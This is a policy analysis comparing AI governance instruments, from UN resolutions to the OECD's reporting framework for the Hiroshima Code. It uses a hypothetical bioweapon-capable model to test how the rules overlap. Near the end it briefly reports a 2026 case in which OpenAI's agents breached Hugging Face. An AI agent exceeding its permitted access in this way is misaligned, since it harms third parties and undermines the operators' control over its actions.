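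Some countries may also remain outside the treaty. Those that took no part in the negotiations can join only after it enters into force, by invitation and with the unanimous consent of the existing parties. China signed the Bletchley Declaration but did not take part in the treaty negotiations.

### How far it reaches catastrophic risks

The Convention does not mention the weapons, offensive cyber capabilities or self-copying models on the Code's list of risks. It covers them only through their effects. For example, an attack that killed thousands of people would violate the right to life, so a party should address the risk that an AI system makes such an attack easier. The preamble also encourages governments to consider wider risks, including those to human health.

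In the earlier example of a developer whose model could help a novice obtain a pathogen, the research exemption would probably apply before release, unless the testing was itself dangerous. After release, the home government would have to address the risk, but under Article 3(1)(b) it could accept the company's own safety framework as an appropriate measure. The Convention would give the government no threshold for checking that framework. If a defence ministry developed the model, the Convention would not apply.

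The explanatory report addresses the problem of control more directly. It says that where AI takes or informs decisions that affect human rights, human oversight should, where appropriate, include built-in constraints that the system cannot override. This guidance is useful for a system that decides asylum claims, but it was not written for autonomous frontier models. The report is also not an authoritative interpretation of the treaty.

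### The first UN resolutions

All 193 UN member states have a vote in the General Assembly. The Assembly can make recommendations, set up UN bodies and approve the UN's budget, but it cannot oblige a state to pass a law or a company to test a model. Its resolutions on AI are therefore soft law. They carry political weight because so many governments support them, and diplomats can quote the agreed wording in later negotiations. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) argues that states still make the decisions in such processes, even when companies and civil society take part.

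The Assembly adopted resolution 78/265, its first devoted to AI, without a vote on 21 March 2024. The US led the drafting, and more than 120 countries, including China, co-sponsored the text. It concerns how "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, the phrase the G7 had used in 2023, can support sustainable development. The Assembly called on states not to use AI systems that cannot comply with human rights law or that pose undue risks to human rights. It also encouraged testing before deployment, ways for outsiders to report vulnerabilities, and labels or watermarks for AI-generated content, all of which are in the Code. The resolution warns of "improper or malicious" design and use but does not single out biological weapons or loss of control, and it sets no thresholds.

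China led resolution 78/311, which the Assembly adopted without a vote on 1 July 2024. More than 140 countries co-sponsored it, including the US. It concerns capacity-building, meaning help for countries that lack the skills, computing power, data or infrastructure to develop and use AI. It also calls for a fair, open and non-discriminatory business environment, which reads like a criticism of American limits on exports of advanced chips. The Code touches on capacity-building only lightly, where it encourages building AI that helps with global challenges. Many governments outside the G7 consider access to the technology at least as urgent as the danger of the most advanced models.

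Both resolutions cover only non-military AI. The Assembly has dealt with military AI separately, beginning in December 2024 with resolution 79/239, which the Netherlands and South Korea led.

World leaders adopted the Global Digital Compact on 22 September 2024 as an annex to a broader UN agreement, the Pact for the Future. Most of the Compact is about digital matters other than AI, such as internet access and data, but governments also agreed to create an international scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue on AI governance. This was a more definite result than either earlier resolution had produced, because the UN could create both without relying on national laws.

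### The scientific panel and the Global Dialogue

The Assembly set up both bodies on 26 August 2025 in resolution 79/325, again without a vote, and limited their scope to non-military AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity. It assesses evidence and does not recommend policy. Its *Preliminary Report* (2026) describes a "strictly scientific, non-political mandate" to document where scientists agree and disagree.

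Even so, the panel's creation became contentious. When the Assembly appointed the members in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour, while the US and Paraguay voted against. The US had led the first resolution less than two years earlier. An American scientist nevertheless sits on the panel, as do scientists from China, Brazil, Senegal and Singapore. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who also chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, and Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner.

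The panel released its preliminary report on 1 July 2026. According to UN News' *‘The science is here’* (2026), the report covers seven areas and warns that safeguards are not keeping pace with capabilities. The United Nations (2026) called it the first global, independent scientific assessment of AI and expects a comprehensive report in 2027. The *International AI Safety Report* had already reviewed much of the evidence on risks, so the claim to be first depends on the word "global". The panel's advantage is its mandate from all UN members, including countries that had no part in the Bletchley and Seoul summits.

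The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance followed in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, co-chaired by El Salvador and Estonia. More than 3,000 people attended, including over 60 ministers and delegations from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* (2026). Opening the meeting, UN Secretary-General António Guterres warned that societies were the subject of an experiment run "without a plan, and without consent", as United Nations in Ukraine reported in *New Global Dialogue Urges to Shape AI Around People, Rights, and Trust* (2026).

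The meeting produced a summary by the co-chairs, not rules. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas of "emerging convergence" from the meeting. Two are that AI holds promise for development if countries build capacity as well as gain access, and that gaps in computing power, data and skills shape who can develop and govern AI. Both are closer to the Chinese-led resolution than to the Code. In *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, Aneja and Gupta (2026), of the research group Digital Futures Lab, still saw the Dialogue as a rare opportunity as other avenues for cooperation shrink.

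Finlay and Paula Bogantes Zamora, Costa Rica's technology minister, co-led the discussions on safety and wanted more. In *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI* (Finlay, 2026), they called for independent tests of new systems against agreed thresholds before release. They also complained that scientists and diplomats work separately, and asked for a formal channel from the panel to the Dialogue before its next session in May 2027. They proposed that the UN develop a common baseline for safety from existing texts, including the Code and the Seoul Commitments. This would bring those texts to countries that had no say in writing them, but the UN could only recommend the baseline, and someone would still have to set the thresholds.

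## Where the instruments overlap, differ and connect

The table compares the instruments. It also includes the EU AI Act and the EU Code of Practice because many companies that support the Hiroshima Code also sell in Europe. Providers of general-purpose models can follow the Code of Practice, published in 2025, to show that they comply with the Act.

| Instrument | Date | Author | Addressed to | Legal force | Main risks covered | Follow-up |
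|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Code | October 2023 | G7 | Developers of advanced AI systems | Voluntary | Weapons, cyberattacks, self-copying models, bias, privacy, threats to democracy | Voluntary public reports to the OECD |
| Bletchley Declaration | November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Mostly the governments themselves | Political statement | Catastrophic misuse and loss of control | Further summits |
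| Seoul Commitments | May 2024 | 16 companies, later 20 | The companies themselves | Voluntary | Severe risks from frontier AI | Each company's safety framework |
| First UN resolutions | March to September 2024 | UN General Assembly | Mostly states | Recommendations | Breaches of human rights, unequal access to AI | Scientific panel and Global Dialogue |
| The Convention | Open for signature since September 2024 | Council of Europe | States and the EU | Binding on parties once in force | Harm to human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Reports to the Conference of the Parties |
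| EU AI Act and EU Code of Practice | 2024 and 2025 | EU | Companies that supply or use AI in the EU | The Act binds; the EU Code of Practice is voluntary | Harm to health, safety and rights; large-scale risks from the most capable models | Enforcement by the European Commission and national authorities |

### One dangerous model under six sets of rules

A hypothetical US developer has signed the Seoul Commitments, reports to the OECD and sells in the EU, where it follows the EU Code of Practice. Shortly before release, its testers find that a new model gives novices real help towards making a biological weapon. No court or regulator has decided such a case, so the analysis below is one reading of the texts.

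The instruments overlap most on testing. The Hiroshima Code lists biological weapons among its risks, and they also fall within the severe risks covered by the Seoul Commitments. The EU Code of Practice requires signatories with the most capable models, which would include this developer, to assess the same risk. The company could run one set of tests and use the results for all three. The Bletchley Declaration and the first UN resolution also encourage testing, but not in enough detail to change what the company does.

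The company must then decide whether to release the model. Under the Code, release is "not acceptable" if it would pose "substantial" risks, a term the G7 did not define. Under the Seoul Commitments, the company compares the model with the threshold it has already published, and withholds the model if safeguards cannot bring the risk below that level. Under the EU Code of Practice, it releases the model only if the remaining risk meets the acceptance criteria it wrote in advance and gave to the Commission. The company makes the judgement in all three cases, but a public authority can overrule it only in the EU. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission's powers to request information, obtain access to a model or order a recall began on 2 August 2026.

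The instruments differ more on whom the company should tell. The G7 Code encourages it to share dangerous capabilities with public authorities "as appropriate". Under the Seoul Commitments, it can give the US government details that are too sensitive to publish. If it releases the model in Europe, it must send the Commission's AI Office a report on the model's risks by the time of release. The EU Code of Practice also sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents, which ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) gives as two days for serious disruption to critical infrastructure and 15 days for serious harm to someone's health. These deadlines apply only when a model has caused harm or probably has, so a worrying test result would not trigger them. If the company shelved the model, none of the texts in the table would clearly require it to tell any government what it had found.

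The company might not mention the discovery in its next report to the OECD either. It would describe how it sets thresholds and who approves a release, but the questions are about its general practices, and the OECD tells organisations to leave out sensitive information.

The US government would have almost no obligations. It has signed the Convention but not ratified it, and even if it ratified, the Convention's research exemption would probably cover an unreleased model. The UN resolutions are only recommendations. The EU has ratified the Convention but would act through the AI Act.

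The company could also release the model everywhere except Europe. Most of its EU duties would then not apply to that model, and it would be left with the Code and the promises it made in Seoul.

### The reporting framework

The main attempt to connect these rules is the OECD's reporting framework, a public questionnaire about how organisations apply the Code. It began on 7 February 2025, according to Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Reporting Framework*. The questionnaire has seven sections, which between them cover all eleven of the Code's actions:

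- identifying and evaluating risks (actions 1, 4, 6 and 10)
- managing risks and securing information (1, 2, 4, 6, 10 and 11)
- transparency about advanced AI systems (3, 4, 5, 10 and 11)
- governance and incidents (2, 4, 5, 10 and 11)
- marking AI-generated content (7 and 10)
- research on safety and societal risks (1, 7 and 8)
- human and global interests (9)

The first version of the questionnaire had 39 questions, nearly all open-ended. On 28 May 2026 the OECD (2026) launched version 2.0, after a pilot with organisations from seven countries. The OECD wanted more small and medium-sized companies to take part, and the new version marks which questions suit model developers, application developers and deployers (organisations that put AI systems to use). Many questions combine tick boxes with space for an explanation, so readers can count how many organisations report a practice. The questionnaire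 is still long, with 31 numbered questions and more than 40 follow-ups.

Several of the changes in the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* connect the Code to other instruments. One question is about the thresholds at which severe risks become "unreasonable", a word in action 1 that the G7 never defined. A note refers organisations to the thresholds of the Seoul Commitments, and the question invites examples of "intolerable" risk, the Seoul term. An organisation without thresholds can describe how it makes decisions instead. Elsewhere, organisations can tick the Convention or the EU Code of Practice as a standard they use, and say whether a government AI safety institute took part in their testing. Two other additions come from the voluntary commitments that companies made in New Delhi in February 2026.

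The connection to the UN has weakened. The OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* had two questions about the UN's Sustainable Development Goals in its first version. In version 2.0, the OECD asks about projects with "societal or public benefits" and does not mention the goals.

### Who reports

Nineteen organisations submitted the first reports in spring 2025, and the total reached 25 by the end of the year. Another 31 organisations reported between June and September 2026, and the OECD published their reports together on 2 October. Nine of them came from France, seven from Japan, six from the US and four from Canada. France, which held the G7 presidency in 2026, had none the year before. Four more reports followed in November.

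Only six of the 20 companies that signed the Seoul Commitments have submitted a report, and all six had also published a safety framework. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI reported in both 2025 and 2026, Amazon reported in 2025, and Cohere reported for the first time in 2026. Amazon and Mistral were among more than 50 organisations that pledged in May 2026 to use the new version, but neither had done so by late November. Meta and xAI have never reported. Inflection AI, an early supporter of the Code, is not among the six.

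Many of the other reporting organisations, including the Paris transport operator RATP and a preparatory school in South Korea, do not build advanced models. The OECD now welcomes such organisations, and a customer may well want to know how a transport company manages AI. But because they report too, a rise in the number of reports does not show that more of the developers the Code addresses are following it.

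The HAIP Friends Group, a group of governments that supports the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP), has 57 member countries. In January 2026, organisations from 13 of them were ineligible to report, according to *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). One of the 13 was the United Arab Emirates, home of two Seoul signatories.

The OECD expects organisations to report every year. Of the 25 that reported in 2025, 16 had reported again by late November 2026. Under the rules in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, an organisation that goes more than a year without reporting can lose its listing.

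### What the reports contain

The OECD (2025) analysed the first 20 reports and found that many organisations were developing increasingly sophisticated ways to evaluate and reduce risks, including adversarial testing and the use of AI tools to study how models behave. The finding relies on the organisations' own accounts, and those with the best practices had the most reason to report.

Bogen and colleagues were more critical after reading 24 of the 2025 reports, surveying 110 people and interviewing some of those involved. The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten mixed these with details of particular models, and one wrote mostly about its models, which made the reports hard to compare. Companies often described red-teaming but rarely gave results such as error rates. Most did not clearly separate what they already did from what they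 planned to do.

Some of the best-known model developers relied heavily on links to their own policies and system cards. This saves them work, but a company can change a linked page after submitting its report. Bogen and colleagues also blamed the questions, many of which asked only whether an organisation did something. The Brookings Institution, which published the study, receives donations from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, all of which had submitted reports, though the study does not portray large developers favourably.

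The tick-boxes in version 2.0 deal with part of this problem. In November 2026, the OECD's *Inside AI risk management* began a series of articles on the 31 new reports. A fuller analysis will cover reports that arrive by 15 January 2027.

The second article, the OECD's *Governing agentic AI* of 1 December, uses the new format to examine AI agents, which are systems that plan and act with some autonomy. Russo and Choi counted 26 organisations that build or deploy them. Twenty reported specific practices for identifying the risks of agents, but only eight described assessments that went beyond the model to the tools, data and other systems it could reach. This finding is useful because an agent's access to a payment system may matter more than anything in the model itself. The questionnaire reflects current technology better than the Code, which was written in 2023 and mentions tool use only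 briefly.

### Nobody checks the answers

Supporters argue that reporting builds trust, and the OECD's *The HAIP reporting framework* calls transparency "the foundation of trust". Business customers could also use the reports to compare suppliers. One objection is that a company can write whatever it likes. The OECD publishes each report in full but does not "review, screen, verify, or redact" it. Under the pilot's rules, OECD staff check that the organisation is eligible, has answered every question and has supplied working links.

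A company has some reasons to report truthfully. It has to attest that its answers are accurate to the best of its knowledge, and because the answers are public, employees, customers or journalists can contradict them. The OECD can also ask for supporting information that it does not publish, and can delist an organisation whose conduct does not match its report. But it has not assigned anyone to look for such mismatches, so delisting would probably depend on a leak or a scandal.

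Bogen and colleagues recommended that organisations state which parts of a report an independent auditor has checked, who did it and what they found. This would help readers without turning the OECD into a regulator. They also heard that companies might resist closer comparison if it exposed weaknesses. In an earlier study by University of Tokyo researchers, participants objected to a proposal to rank or score the reports. For now, a report is good evidence of what a company is willing to say in public, but it is weak evidence of what the company does. In the biological weapon example, a reader could learn that the developer has a threshold, but not that a model had just crossed it.

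### Reusing work done for the EU

Regulatory interoperability means deliberate overlap and consistency between sets of rules, so that work done for one also serves another. The best measurement of it here comes from the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA), a French AI safety organisation, which compared version 2.0 with the EU AI Act and the EU Code of Practice in June 2026. Ségerie and Salter report in the OECD's *Bridging frameworks* that EU requirements cover 80% of the questions, "with 58% of these having strong or partial alignment".

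If "these" has its plain meaning, the second figure (58%) is a share of the 80%, so about 46% of all the questions are strongly or partially aligned (0.58 × 0.80 = 0.464). Roughly another third concern something that the EU also regulates but match its requirements poorly, and the remaining fifth have no EU counterpart. If CeSIA counted the 31 numbered questions, about 14 would be at least partly aligned. The summary does not separate partial from strong alignment, and a company could still have a good deal to write where alignment is only partial.

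Ségerie and Salter conclude that a company can reuse much of its EU evidence when it reports to the OECD. That seems right, but CeSIA's figures do not show that an OECD report would supply much of the evidence the EU requires. CeSIA measured how much of the OECD's questionnaire the EU rules cover, and a company could answer every question while meeting few of its EU duties. The OECD also warns that taking part does not amount to compliance with any other framework.

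The main difference is legal force. An OECD report is entirely voluntary. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) describes a law that already applies in part and, after amendments in 2026, will take full effect in 2028. A company may decline to sign the EU Code of Practice, but it must then show another way that it complies with the Act. *The GPAI Code of Practice*, from the European think tank interface, calls the code "more or less a manual for compliance" and a guide to how the Commission will probably interpret the law.

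The two systems also have different readers. Much of what a company gives the Commission is confidential, so it can include dangerous details and trade secrets, whereas everything in an OECD report is public. The developer in the example would therefore have to rewrite its EU documents before reusing them, removing the parts that matter most for judging the model. However, the public and governments outside the EU can read the OECD report but have no right to see the EU documents.

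### Is fragmentation a problem?

Fragmentation means having several sets of rules on one subject, with different terms, members and demands. Critics say it duplicates work, leaves companies unsure of their duties and lets them choose the weakest forum. Defenders reply that several forums can include more countries, try out different ideas and specialise. Both sides can find support in the table and the example.

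Duplication seems the weakest of the complaints, at least for large developers. The company in the example tests its model once and describes the results several times, which is tedious but affordable for a firm that can train a frontier model. It is harder for small companies, which Bogen and colleagues found often lacked the staff and policy knowledge to report. In the OECD's *HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage*, the software company Salesforce presents the reporting framework as a way to reduce fragmentation. Salesforce has reported twice and has an interest in the framework's success. CeSIA's figures suggest that the framework would save companies some of the repeated work, but not all of it.

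The complaint about unclear duties is more serious. The same model could pose a "substantial" risk under the Code, stay below an "intolerable" one under the Seoul Commitments and count as "acceptable" in the EU, and the company mostly decides what each of these words means. But the words are vague because governments and companies were not willing to agree to more precise ones, and combining the three standards in one document would not change that.

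Following the Code does not excuse a company from the AI Act, or the reverse, so a company cannot avoid the stricter one by following the other. It could, however, escape the only binding rules in the table by not selling in Europe. Governments have a similar choice under the Convention, which allows them to rely on voluntary measures for private companies.

A case from 2026 supports both sides. OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, by the British research organisation GovAI, reports that Californian officials said the breach fell below the state's legal threshold for reporting, but that OpenAI notified the EU authorities. The same event therefore counted differently in two places, as critics of fragmentation would expect. But under California's rule alone, no regulator would have had a right to be told about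 the breach, so the EU rules filled a gap. Neither set of rules guaranteed an independent investigation. Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that in November 2026 the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

The argument about membership is sound but limited. China joined the Bletchley Declaration and supported the UN resolutions, and it seems very unlikely to join a code written by the G7. But the forums with the most members have also produced the least demanding texts on dangerous models. Wide membership has given more countries a voice, but it has not added to what the developer in the example is expected to do.

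There is better evidence that separate instruments allow experiment. In Seoul in 2024, companies promised to set risk thresholds, which the Code did not have. The EU Code of Practice then required signatories with the most capable models to define levels of acceptable risk, and in 2026 the OECD added its question about thresholds. If the G7 had insisted on a single text in 2023, thresholds might have had to wait until all its members agreed to a revision. Specialisation has also worked. Nobody would gain from merging the Convention's rules on challenging decisions about welfare payments with a safety framework about pathogens.

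Differences between instruments are much harder to defend when they deal with the same danger. Differences between companies' biological thresholds, or between definitions of an incident, do not help a particular region or kind of user, and they make it harder for governments to compare the information they receive. Habuka and Socol de la Osa treat the Code as a step towards a common framework. The UN's *Safe, secure and trustworthy AI* also lists a discussion of the "interoperability and compatibility" of approaches as part of the Global Dialogue. Uuk reported in late November that Brussels was considering a global deal on AI after the US midterm elections.
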